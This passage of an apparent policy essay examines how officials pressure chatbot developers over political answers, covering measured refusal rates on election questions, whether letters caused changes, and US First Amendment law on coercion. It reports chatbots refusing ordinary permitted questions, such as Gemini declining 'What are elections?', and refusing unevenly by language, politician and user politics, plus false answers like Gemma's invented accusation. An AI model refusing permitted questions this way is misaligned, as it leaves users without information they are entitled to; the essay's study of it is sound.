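The details suggest that Google was not doing Trump a favour. Tests by Ars Technica, described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'*, found that AI Mode also avoided naming the winners of the 2012 and 2024 elections, and a block meant to please Trump would be unlikely to hide his own victory. The tests also found that repeating a question sometimes produced the right answer, and that AI Mode was more direct when the testers connected through Canada, France, Russia or Taiwan. Google blamed a technical problem on 29 October, and Playtech's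 *Gafa Google AI Mode* (2026) later found that AI Mode named Biden.

### What refusals cost

Refusing to answer election questions can be a sensible policy. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a test of six chatbots on German elections, recommended that developers train chatbots not to give information on the electoral process. Gemini and Copilot already declined such questions. Errors by chatbots that do answer support this recommendation. NPR reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of answers from seven AI products about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

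Chatbots apply these blocks inconsistently. In *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, Haman and Školník (2024) used a standard prompt to ask Gemini and ChatGPT about each of the 27 EU countries, once a day around the June 2024 European election. The chatbots were to score every party from 0 to 10 on whether people should vote for it and on its effect on society. Gemini responded to 139 of 648 prompts, or 21%. It responded 17 times out of 24 for Cyprus, 13 times for the Netherlands and once for Poland. It never responded for seven countries, including Spain and Romania.

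Few people would miss a chatbot's advice on how to vote. ChatGPT never refused, and its average voting recommendation score was 7.06 for the Greens' group and 2.78 for the nationalist Identity and Democracy group. But Gemini also refused to answer "What are elections?", although refusing that question protected nobody.

Language made an even larger difference on Microsoft's Copilot. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, wrote 100 questions in English about the 2024 European and American elections, translated them into nine other languages and asked each version twice. Copilot blocked 93% of the English questions about the European election and 23% of the Greek ones. For the American election, the rates ran from 96% in English to 20% in German. The blocks may have protected voters from false information or kept useful information from them, and either effect would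 have been much stronger for English speakers than for Greek or German speakers.

In a smaller test in five languages, the same researchers found that Gemini answered only 2% of election prompts, while ChatGPT blocked very few. ChatGPT's answers included the false claim that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

Refusals also depend on the politician. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals. Gemini with its default safety filters refused more often than any other Western model. It refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. This pattern would fit Google's election policy, although the researchers could not see what triggered the filter.

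Uneven refusals can favour a politician even if nobody intended it. Urman and Makhortykh found that Bard consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search had the information. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku refused to estimate how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris but gave an estimate for Trump. A screenshot of those two replies would look partisan, but the cause could simply be a difference in the prompts.

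Whether a chatbot refuses can also depend on the user's politics. On the abortion questions in Timoneda's audit, GPT refused 7% of the time, while the five other systems refused between 76% and 100% of the time. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservative users significantly more often than liberal ones. A developer that responds to a complaint about slant by adding refusals could therefore create a new slant in who gets an answer.

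Test results can depend on how the tester accesses the chatbot. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused 10% of prompts about the European election when researchers typed them in by hand, but none when they used the programming interface.

Outright refusal was fairly rare in a more recent test. In 2026, Phan and colleagues asked five leading models to argue one side of political subjects. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%. Gemini's refusal rate was no longer unusual, though these requests were not specifically about elections.

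### Which changes officials caused

Officials' letters cannot have caused several of the apparent successes, because the companies made those changes before the letters were sent. The evidence of influence is strongest when a company makes the specific change an official asked for soon after the request and had shown no sign of planning it.

| Episode | What changed | Days from official complaint to change | Other likely causes | Evidence that officials caused it |
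|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Modi, February 2024 | Unspecified fix | 1 | Outcry on X | Moderate |
| Gemini on Indian elections, March 2024 | Election questions blocked | 18 | Plan from December 2023, approaching election | Weak |
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Pictures of people paused | 9 days before Jordan's letter | User anger, press criticism | None for the letter |
| Meta AI on the Trump shooting, July 2024 | Answers updated | At least 2 weeks before Comer's letter | User complaints | None for the letter |
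| Grok's ballot deadlines, July 2024 | False answer corrected | 5 days before the letter | Public criticism | None for the letter |
| Grok's election answers, August 2024 | Link to Vote.gov added | At most 21 | Press coverage | Strong |
| Ranking of presidents, July 2025 | Nothing known | No change | None | None |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Hate speech filter announced | 3 days before the first letter from Congress | Public outrage | None for the letters |
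| Gemma's false accusation, October 2025 | Model removed from AI Studio | Within hours of the letter's publication | Fear of a defamation suit | Strong |
| AI Mode on the 2020 election, October 2026 | Winner named again | No official complaint known | User complaints, press tests | None |

Some of the letters came after the changes, so they cannot have caused them. Officials may still have had an influence, because a company that expects a hearing may fix its chatbot before anyone in Congress writes to it. Google had dealt with angry congressional committees for years before it paused Gemini's image generation, and nobody outside the company knows how much that experience affected the decision.

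Developers also respond quickly when no official is involved, so a fast response is weak evidence that government pressure caused it. In May 2024, Google's new AI summaries included the false claim that Barack Obama had been a Muslim president and a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google corrected the Obama answer immediately because it broke the company's content policies, and made more than a dozen technical improvements within weeks of the launch, according to AP's *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*. The article mentions ridicule and safety concerns but no official complaint. Gemma's removal looks different because Google did more than correct one answer, and acted just after a senator had told it to shut the model down.

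Copilot's election block may have had more than one cause. In early May 2024 the Dutch programme Nieuwsuur, working with Stanusch's group, reported that the chatbot would plan propaganda campaigns. Microsoft promised safeguards, and the block appeared that month. But the European Commission had already asked Microsoft in March how Bing was handling the election risks of generative AI, and on 17 May it demanded internal documents. Microsoft had reasons to satisfy both the journalists and the regulator, and pressure from either might have been enough to prompt the block.

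Investor pressure is easier to rule out because share price movements have exact dates. Alphabet's shares fell sharply on 26 February 2024, four days after Google paused Gemini's images, so the fall cannot explain the pause, though it could have made Google more cautious about Indian elections two weeks later. The company's own wish to fix errors is the hardest cause to exclude, since a developer embarrassed by a false answer would want to correct it whoever complained.

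### An audit that could test for cause

A better test would need records from before the complaint. Researchers would put a fixed set of prompts about politicians and contested issues to several chatbots every day, through the websites ordinary users see, and save each full answer with its date, model name and country. When an official complained about one chatbot, the researchers could compare its answers on the disputed topic before and after.

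That comparison alone could mislead, because the developer might have released a new version that week. So the researchers would also track control topics that nobody had complained about. They would track other chatbots whose developers had received no letter, in case an approaching election was making the whole industry more cautious.

Let Δ stand for the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, between the two periods. The estimated effect is then:

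Effect = (Δ complained-of chatbot, disputed topic − Δ complained-of chatbot, control topics) − (Δ other chatbots, disputed topic − Δ other chatbots, control topics)

Suppose the refusal rate of the chatbot that drew complaints rises by 50 percentage points on the disputed topic and 5 on the control topics, while the other chatbots' rates rise by 3 on the disputed topic and 1 on the control topics. The estimate is (50 − 5) − (3 − 1), or 43 points. The same calculation works for other measures, such as the share of answers that give both sides.

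The number of runs required is manageable. Researchers need about 196 runs before the complaint and 196 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one chatbot's refusals from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Running twenty prompts a day for ten days before and ten days after would be enough. The full comparison combines four changes, each with its own random error, so it needs up to four times as many runs for each chatbot and group of topics. Using many different prompts would be better than repeating a few, because repeats of one prompt tend to produce similar answers.

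Nobody can predict which answer will go viral, so the tests would have to run continuously. Metaxa and Engler (2026) make a broader case for permanent monitoring in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, arguing that policymakers and the public need it to understand how AI affects politics.

Even with this audit, it would be hard to separate the effect of an official's letter from that of the outcry that prompted it. Daily records would help when several days passed between the two, as they did with Grok's answers about ballot deadlines. Researchers could also compare many viral answers that drew letters with many that did not. But officials tend to pick the worst answers, which developers also most want to fix. And if a letter to one company scared its rivals into similar changes, the comparison would understate the letter's effect. Only internal messages could show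 what worried the people who decided on the changes.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. Vasilyev's twice-daily tests in 2026 found unannounced changes in several chatbots, but they were not designed around an official complaint. Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 of their questions three months later and found by chance that Copilot's blocking had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Microsoft gave little explanation. If a politician had complained about Copilot's refusals during those months, the drop would have looked like a concession.

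Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the closest study to a test of political pressure, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. This counts against the idea that developers have broadly retuned their chatbots to suit the party in power. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because a company could block one question about a president without changing its chatbot's quiz score. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also repeatedly refused to answer the quiz questions.

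## Where United States law separates persuasion from coercion

American officials may criticise a chatbot's answer as harshly as they like and urge the developer to change it, but they may not threaten to punish the developer in order to suppress lawful speech. The rule comes from the First Amendment, which restricts governments but not private companies. None of the developers that received letters about political answers appears to have sued, so the best guide to how a court would treat those letters is a series of rulings about books, insurance and social media.

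### The rule from *Bantam Books* to *Vullo*

The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to educate the public about publications unsuitable for minors. The commission could not punish anyone, but it sent a book distributor lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded the company that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the local police had the lists too. A police officer then visited to check what the distributor had done. The distributor withdrew the books, and the publishers sued.

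The commission replied that it had only advised booksellers of their legal rights. The Court held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because it had reasonably understood the notices as threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) points out that the Court still allowed officials to consult a business if they genuinely wanted to help it follow the law.

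In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the rule to a regulator with much more power. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that in February 2018 she told executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back that business. All nine justices held that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable person could take the official's conduct, in context, as "a threat of adverse government action" meant to silence or penalise a speaker, according to a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*.

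An offer of leniency can therefore be as coercive as a threat. Some of the insurance the NRA had endorsed was illegal, and Vullo could enforce the law against it, but she could not use that enforcement to silence the NRA. By the same reasoning, an attorney general with a sound deception case against a chatbot developer could bring it, but could not use the prospect of a lawsuit to make the chatbot's answers more favorable to a president.

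The NRA won on the legal principle but got no damages from Vullo. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier rulings had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The court wrote that a reasonable official in her position would probably have thought her conduct permissible, in a passage quoted in the NRA's *Petition for Certiorari* (2025). The Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's appeal on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

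A chatbot developer might have a better chance of winning damages, because an official who objects to a chatbot's answer is plainly objecting to what it expresses, whereas selling insurance is not speech. Qualified immunity also does not prevent a court from issuing an injunction ordering the official to stop.

To separate persuasion from coercion, several appeals courts look at four factors:

- the official's choice of words and tone
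- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case. The Supreme Court called the factors helpful guideposts, and Justice Neil Gorsuch warned lower courts not to let them replace the underlying question of whether the official had conveyed a threat. The official's power is particularly important, because a business is less likely to feel free to ignore an official who can investigate or fine it.

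### A senator's letter about a book

The closest precedent for legislators' letters about chatbots is *Kennedy v. Warren*, a 2023 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September 2021, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon's chief executive that the company's search results and bestseller labels were promoting a book containing misinformation about COVID-19. She called Amazon's conduct "potentially unlawful" and asked for a public report and a plan to change its algorithms within 14 days. The book's authors and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had written the foreword, sued her.

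The court refused to grant an injunction, and all four factors favoured Warren. Her language was strong, but she asked Amazon to act and did not order it to. As one of 100 senators, she had no power to penalise Amazon by herself. There was no evidence that Amazon had changed its algorithms because it felt threatened. She had suggested that Amazon might be breaking the law, but she had not said that anything would happen if it ignored her.

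Members of Congress may also have a defence that state attorneys general lack, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives members immunity for legislative acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one court has relied on this immunity to dismiss a lawsuit over a member's communications with companies, and that others have dismissed similar lawsuits because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

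### Why users rarely have standing

The Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) on standing, the requirement that a person who sues has suffered, or is about to suffer, an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had accused the Biden administration of coercing platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections.

The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing. The platforms had their own reasons to restrict the posts at issue and had begun doing so before many of the officials' messages. Each plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular restriction to pressure from a particular official. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that this was likely to happen to them again, and the officials' contact with the platforms had largely subsided.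 The Court didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have decided that question.

Chatbot users would face the same problem. If a chatbot refused to rank presidents after an attorney general complained about its ranking, a user would have to show that the complaint caused the refusal, although the developer may have already planned the change or made it out of embarrassment. Some of the *Murthy* plaintiffs claimed a right to read other people's posts, which the Court found too broad because it would have let almost any social media user sue. A chatbot user whose own question is refused has a more direct complaint, but would still need evidence of the cause, which is usually inside the company.

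The case ended with a settlement in March 2026. The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed to restrictions on three federal agencies. The settlement is a court-enforceable consent decree that bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they remove or suppress protected posts. The ban covers indirect and informal threats, according to the wording published in the Louisiana Attorney General's office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they do not add a threat.

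The decree does not protect most chatbots, because it covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. It also does not bind Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or any state. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* objects that the plaintiffs were celebrating a case they had lost. The objection has some merit, because the administration that signed the decree had already condemned its predecessor's conduct and had little reason to contest the accusations. But the decree can still restrain the agencies under a later president who disagrees.

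Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, welcomed the result in her office's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, saying that "Missouri will not allow politicians to police speech". Her predecessor, Andrew Bailey, had sent the chatbot companies the demand about their rankings of presidents.

### Investigations as retaliation

An official can also violate the First Amendment by investigating someone as punishment for their speech. The leading recent cases began in November 2023, when Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported that X had placed major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, opened a consumer-protection investigation of Media Matters and demanded documents about its funding, reporting and communications with advertisers.

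In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an injunction against that demand. To win a retaliation claim, the court explained, a plaintiff must prove that the First Amendment protected its conduct, that the official responded with something harsh enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the protected conduct caused the official's response. The evidence of Paxton's motive included a press release that called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" and the fact that he had encouraged other attorneys general to investigate it. He did not dispute on appeal that he had been retaliating.

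Media Matters also had detailed evidence of harm. Its editors had declined to publish two articles, its reporter had left details out of others, and outside groups had reduced their cooperation. Twitter lost a similar case in 2022 because it lacked such evidence. Paxton had demanded documents from the company after it banned Donald Trump, but the Ninth Circuit found its claim that he had chilled its speech too vague. A chatbot developer would resemble Twitter more than Media Matters, because it would also be a large technology company objecting to interference with its content rules. It would need to identify the answers, policies or tests that its staff had changed.

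Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, also investigated Media Matters, accusing the group of soliciting donations by fraud. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta blocked his demand too, finding strong evidence that consumer protection was a pretext. Bailey had admitted coordinating with Paxton, described the group in ideological terms and linked the investigation to the coming election, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Missouri attorney general subpoenas Media Matters after report on X* (2024). Mehta wrote that Missouri's interest in consumer protection "must give way" when an official uses it to retaliate for protected speech. Missouri dropped the investigation in February 2025 (MediaPost, *Missouri AG Drops Investigation Of Media Matters*). Five months later, Bailey used the same state consumer law against chatbot developers.

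The FTC made its own demand to Media Matters in May 2025. The demand covered the group's financial statements and its communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation, according to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025). Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked it as "a straightforward First Amendment violation", as quoted in the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman at the time, later proposed its policy on ideological steering in AI. A developer under investigation could cite the ruling as evidence of how the agency had treated a political opponent, although the ruling does not make that policy unlawful.

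Until 2026, it was unclear whether the target of a state's demand could go to federal court before a state court had ordered it to comply. Judge Karen Henderson, who agreed with the outcome of the Texas case, thought that a group that censored itself because of an unenforced demand had mostly harmed itself. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court took a broader view of injury in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded the names, addresses and employers of donors to a religious group that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres. All nine justices held that the demand had injured the group because it could deter donors as soon as it arrived.

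The parties' roles were the reverse of those in Missouri. Fischer, in *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight*, describes the investigation as one of several by Democratic regulators into whether such centres mislead patients and donors. A rule that protects chatbot developers from Republican attorneys general therefore also protects conservative groups from Democratic ones.

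The decision makes it somewhat easier for developers to sue early. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, stresses that the Court ruled only on standing and relied on the privacy of donors. The firm suggests that demands for information about editorial judgement might also support standing. Bailey's letters would be harder to challenge, because New Jersey's subpoena commanded compliance and threatened penalties for contempt, whereas Bailey asked Microsoft for "voluntary compliance".

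### Whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech, and whose

All these rulings protect speech, so a developer would first have to show that someone's speech was at stake. A chatbot has no constitutional rights. The rights could belong to the company that shaped the answer, the user who receives it, or a user who publishes it as their own work.

A chatbot company's best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but it explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The government may not override those choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

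Several groups that commented on the FTC's AI proposal extend this reasoning to chatbots. *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (Kazaryan, 2026) argues that developers use the same editorial discretion when they choose training material, shape a model's behaviour and set rules for its output. The ACLU cites as an example OpenAI's published rules, under which ChatGPT should avoid promoting violent extremism and answer factual questions from reliable sources. It distinguishes such choices from using AI to screen job applicants or tenants, which it considers conduct the government can regulate.

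ICLE also cites rulings on search engines, which, like chatbots, answer users' questions automatically. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, a New York court rejected an attempt to hold a Chinese search engine liable for leaving out pro-democracy material. In *Search King v. Google*, another court treated the order of search results as an opinion about which websites matter, and a chatbot's ranking of presidents looks even more like an opinion.

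The comparison is weaker for an answer that nobody at the company intended. Platform staff can write a rule against hateful posts and see which posts it removes, but a developer cannot foresee most of what its model will write. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. The Court also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. A chatbot that mirrors each user's politics, as GPT did on abortion in Timoneda's audit, may be closer to such a feed than to a newspaper.

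A developer's public excuses could further weaken its claim in court that a chatbot's answers are its own considered expression. Google called Gemma's false accusation a hallucination, and xAI called Grok's antisemitic posts a bug. A developer would do better to defend the policy behind the answers, such as declining to rank politicians or presenting both sides, because it can show that people chose that policy.

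In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, early in the lawsuit, to treat chatbot output as speech. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son spent months talking with the company's chatbots and then killed himself. The judge wrote that the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model were speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned alleged harm to a child, not political answers.

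ICLE notes that the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive books, video games and social media posts. Users' rights could therefore protect a chatbot's answers even if the developer's rights do not. It would be most practical for the developer to assert its users' rights, because it can show that an official contacted it.

The law is clearest when a person publishes political content made with AI. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), brought by a man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement, a federal court in California ruled against a state law on deceptive election content. A federal court in Hawaii reached a similar result in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), brought by a satirical website. The ACLU cites both for the principle that AI-generated political speech is protected. But in each case a human author used AI to express a message, so the rulings strongly support somebody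 who publishes a chatbot's satire of a senator but give much weaker support to the chatbot's unprompted opinion of that senator.

Factual errors do not automatically lose protection either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a general exception for false statements. Defamation is an exception, but a politician who sues normally has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. That standard is hard to apply to a sentence no employee had read. If chatbot output is speech, even Grok's wrong ballot deadlines might have been lawful, which is one reason the state officials' polite request was a suitable response.

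### The factors applied to three letters

The table applies the four factors to Bailey's demand, Jim Jordan's 2024 letter to Google's parent company and Marsha Blackburn's first letter about Gemma.

| Factor | Bailey to four developers, July 2025 | Jordan to Alphabet, March 2024 | Blackburn to Google, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Polite request in the letter to Microsoft, "demand" in the press release | Formal request for records and interviews | Told Google to shut the model down |
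| Authority over the recipient | Could investigate and sue | Could compel records through his committee, but not regulate | None alone, but sat on a committee that questioned Google |
| Whether the recipient perceived a threat | Unknown, no visible change | Unknown, feature already paused | Unknown, model withdrawn from one site within hours |
| Adverse consequences mentioned | Breach of consumer law, loss of safe harbour | An existing subpoena, with contempt as the possible penalty | No government penalty, though she called the answer defamation |

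Bailey's demand comes closest to coercion. Like Vullo, he could investigate and sue the companies he wrote to, and he named the legal consequences they might face. His polite wording helps him only a little, because the Supreme Court has held that a threat need not be explicit. His best defence is that he asked for documents and never told anyone to change the ranking. But he complained about the ranking itself and, according to Platformer, said he was resisting a "wave of censorship targeted at our President". Those statements, and his decision not to write to the two companies whose chatbots had put Trump first, are good evidence that he objected to a political opinion. Genevieve Lakier, the law professor, told Platformer that his power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how chatbots rank presidents.

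Jordan's committee could back his letter with a subpoena, but he asked for records and did not demand different pictures. Alphabet would have had trouble getting a court to block a subpoena, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that the Speech or Debate Clause prevented courts from doing so. Alphabet could have refused to comply and raised its objections if Congress tried to punish it, but it would have risked contempt.

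A court would probably treat Blackburn's letter as persuasion, although she used the harshest language and Google acted almost at once. A recipient can comply without feeling threatened, and Google had an obvious reason to withdraw a model that had invented a crime. Blackburn also had little more power than Warren, though her committee seat and her party's majority gave her words some weight. She accused Google of defamation, which is grounds for a lawsuit that any private person could bring.

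Whether an official's pressure is lawful therefore does not depend on how much it achieves. Blackburn's letter was probably lawful even though it had a clear effect, while Bailey's, the most legally doubtful of the three, had no visible effect.

### What a developer would have to prove

A developer could claim coercion, retaliation or both. To prove coercion, it would have to show that a reasonable company would have understood the official's words, in context, as a threat of government punishment aimed at protected speech. To prove retaliation, it would have to show the three elements from the Texas case. Early in a lawsuit, plausible allegations are enough, as they were for the NRA. An immediate injunction requires more, including evidence that the developer will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair.

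The most useful evidence would be an internal message showing that staff changed an answer because they feared the official. Statements about the official's motive would also help, as would proof that companies with more flattering chatbots had escaped the same treatment. A developer that had publicly blamed a technical fault for the change would have to explain why it now blamed a threat.

Lakier and Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, both thought the companies that received Bailey's letters had a strong case. But Douek told Platformer that the formal rule doesn't matter if companies' political incentives are to appease officials. Litigation can be costly even for the winner. In May 2024, a month after winning its injunction against Paxton, Media Matters announced that it was laying off at least a dozen employees. It blamed legal attacks, which also included X's lawsuit. Google and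 OpenAI can afford lawyers more easily, but they have more government business to lose, and changing one answer about a president would harm them far less than a public fight. In the same week that Platformer discussed Bailey's letters, both companies won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each from an administration of Bailey's party.

This reluctance is a bigger obstacle for chatbots than it was in the older cases, where someone else sued after the company under pressure gave in. The publishers sued after their distributor gave in in *Bantam Books*, and the NRA sued after Lloyd's did. A chatbot's answer has no outside author with a reason to defend it, and users will struggle to prove why it changed, so a court may never hear the case if the developer prefers to comply.

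## Whether officials should press developers about political answers

Few people in this debate want officials to keep silent about chatbots. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), Nadine Farid Johnson supports a bill against jawboning but accepts that officials are free to speak and persuade. Courts will seldom hear a case about a chatbot's answer, so officials mostly have to restrain themselves. It therefore matters whether even lawful pressure is a good idea.

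### The case for pressure

Chatbots from a few companies now answer political questions for a very large number of people. America First Legal (2026), a conservative legal group, calls chatbots one of the most consequential media through which Americans form political opinions, and objects that Apple's arrangement with OpenAI steers hundreds of millions of iPhone users towards a single system. A chatbot that officials leave alone is still not neutral if its answers favour whichever side has flooded the internet, as the letter published by the Office of Rep. Lawler argues.

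Voters can remove a senator but not Google's chief executive, so pressure from elected officials can make a company more responsive to the public, as Lakier grants. Citizens may also want to hear officials' opinions. Even the *JAWBONE Act* (Cruz and Wyden, 2026), a Senate bill that would let people sue federal officials for coercing companies over speech, says the public has an interest in hearing from its government.

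Some errors need correcting within days. In June 2026, civil-society organisations told technology companies that redrawn districts and changes in election law had left many Americans confused about where and how to vote (Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026)). An election official who knows the right deadline and sees chatbot answers stating that it has passed would be negligent not to write to the developer. The digital-rights group EFF, which has sued the government over jawboning, warns that treating every such message as unconstitutional would discourage useful, good-faith contact.

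A letter is also easier to withdraw than a statute. India's ministry dropped its permission requirement after two weeks, which is why Nachiappan praised its approach. Chatbots change every few months, and a law written to address one model's faults could still be in force after people stop using that model.

### The case against

Officials have mostly complained about answers concerning themselves or their allies. Chandrasekhar objected to an answer about his prime minister, Bailey to one about his party's president and Blackburn to one about herself. No American official is known to have written to a developer to complain that its chatbot was unfair to the other party's leader, although Schmidt, the Pennsylvania Republican, came close when he objected to the answer about ballot deadlines.

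Officials also choose targets selectively, as Missouri did when it left out the two companies whose chatbots had put Trump first. Even the sponsors of the bill against jawboning see the problem mainly in the other party. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, Ted Cruz, a Republican, blames the Biden administration for pressure over posts about vaccines and elections, while Ron Wyden, a Democrat, calls Trump's threats over late-night television the most blatant example. In Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026), Mike Masnick denies that the Biden administration's requests contained any coercive threats.

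Another concern is that informal pressure can be secret. In October 2025 the US Attorney General demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and Apple did. EFF, which represents the app's creator, has had to sue for the government's messages to Apple, Google and Meta. The app's removal was visible, but users may not notice if a developer quietly changes a chatbot's system prompt after a telephone call.

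Pressure from several governments makes this worse. In R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer argue that companies generally cannot build fifty versions of a chatbot for fifty states, so the strictest state's rules can become the national standard. They were writing about laws, but informal demands could spread in the same way. A developer worried about Delhi, Washington and Missouri may find it easier to give one cautious answer than three different ones, although it could filter answers by country instead. The cautious answer may be a refusal, or a true statement made too vague to offend anyone. A chatbot that used to name the winner of an election might start saying that the result was disputed, which can be accurate but misleading.

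### How the two sides answer each other

Supporters of pressure can reply that self-interest doesn't undermine a true complaint. The victim of a false accusation is usually the first to notice it, and Gemma's story about Blackburn would have been just as false if a Democrat had reported it. They can add that selectivity evens out over time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and gain the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027. Senator Ed Markey has already joked that somebody will need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

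The reply about true complaints is convincing, but the claim that pressure from the two parties evens out is not, because opposite pressures on a company don't cancel. A developer that fears Republicans this year and Democrats the next has a reason to avoid every subject that either party cares about. Cruz himself saw the danger when Brendan Carr, the Republican chair of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters over a remark by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Calvert quotes Cruz as warning that such threats "will end up bad for conservatives" once the other party holds power.

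Opponents also have a good answer to the argument that chatbots' reach justifies pressure. If a small bias in one chatbot can sway tens of millions of people, a small change made to please a senator can too. A president who bullied one newspaper still had to face the rest of the press, but a handful of chatbots serve most users. And although officials are accountable to voters, voters can't judge requests they never see.

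An official can withdraw a letter in an afternoon, but the developer's reaction may last much longer, which weakens the claim that letters are easy to reverse. Google's limits on election answers, for example, outlasted the 2024 elections. Google had planned those limits itself, but a block that a developer imposes to calm a minister could persist in the same way, since no legislature would have to vote on lifting it.

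The reach of chatbots is therefore a much better reason for officials to scrutinize them than to request different answers. Lawler and Gottheimer's question about audits, if answered, would have given the public information without telling any company what to write. The main exception is factual errors, such as wrong deadlines and invented crimes, because officials can show what the right answer is.

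### Pressure on a chatbot's values

Many political questions have no answer that an official could show to be right. Pranesh Prakash, a fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, told Scroll that a person who asks whether somebody is a fascist expects the chatbot to agree with her moral compass, although people have different views of what morality is. An official who objects to the reply is in much the same position as that user, except that a change made for the official applies to everyone.

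Developers have no special authority over these questions either. Shivangi Narayan, who studies the social effects of algorithms, told Scroll that developers' prejudices can affect how they categorise material under words such as "fascist" or "criminal", and that more data will not correct this. So the choice is between values a company built in, perhaps without noticing, and values an official wants it to build in.

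Commercial competition can pull a chatbot towards local values without government pressure. The founder of the Indian chatbot Krutrim advertised it by showing that it said India had been a country before British rule, whereas ChatGPT said India was "not a single unified country in the modern sense". Aditya Mukherjee, a historian at Jawaharlal Nehru University, told Scroll that Krutrim was wrong. Users who disliked Krutrim's answer could choose ChatGPT instead, but they would have lost that choice if the government had pressed both companies to give the patriotic answer.

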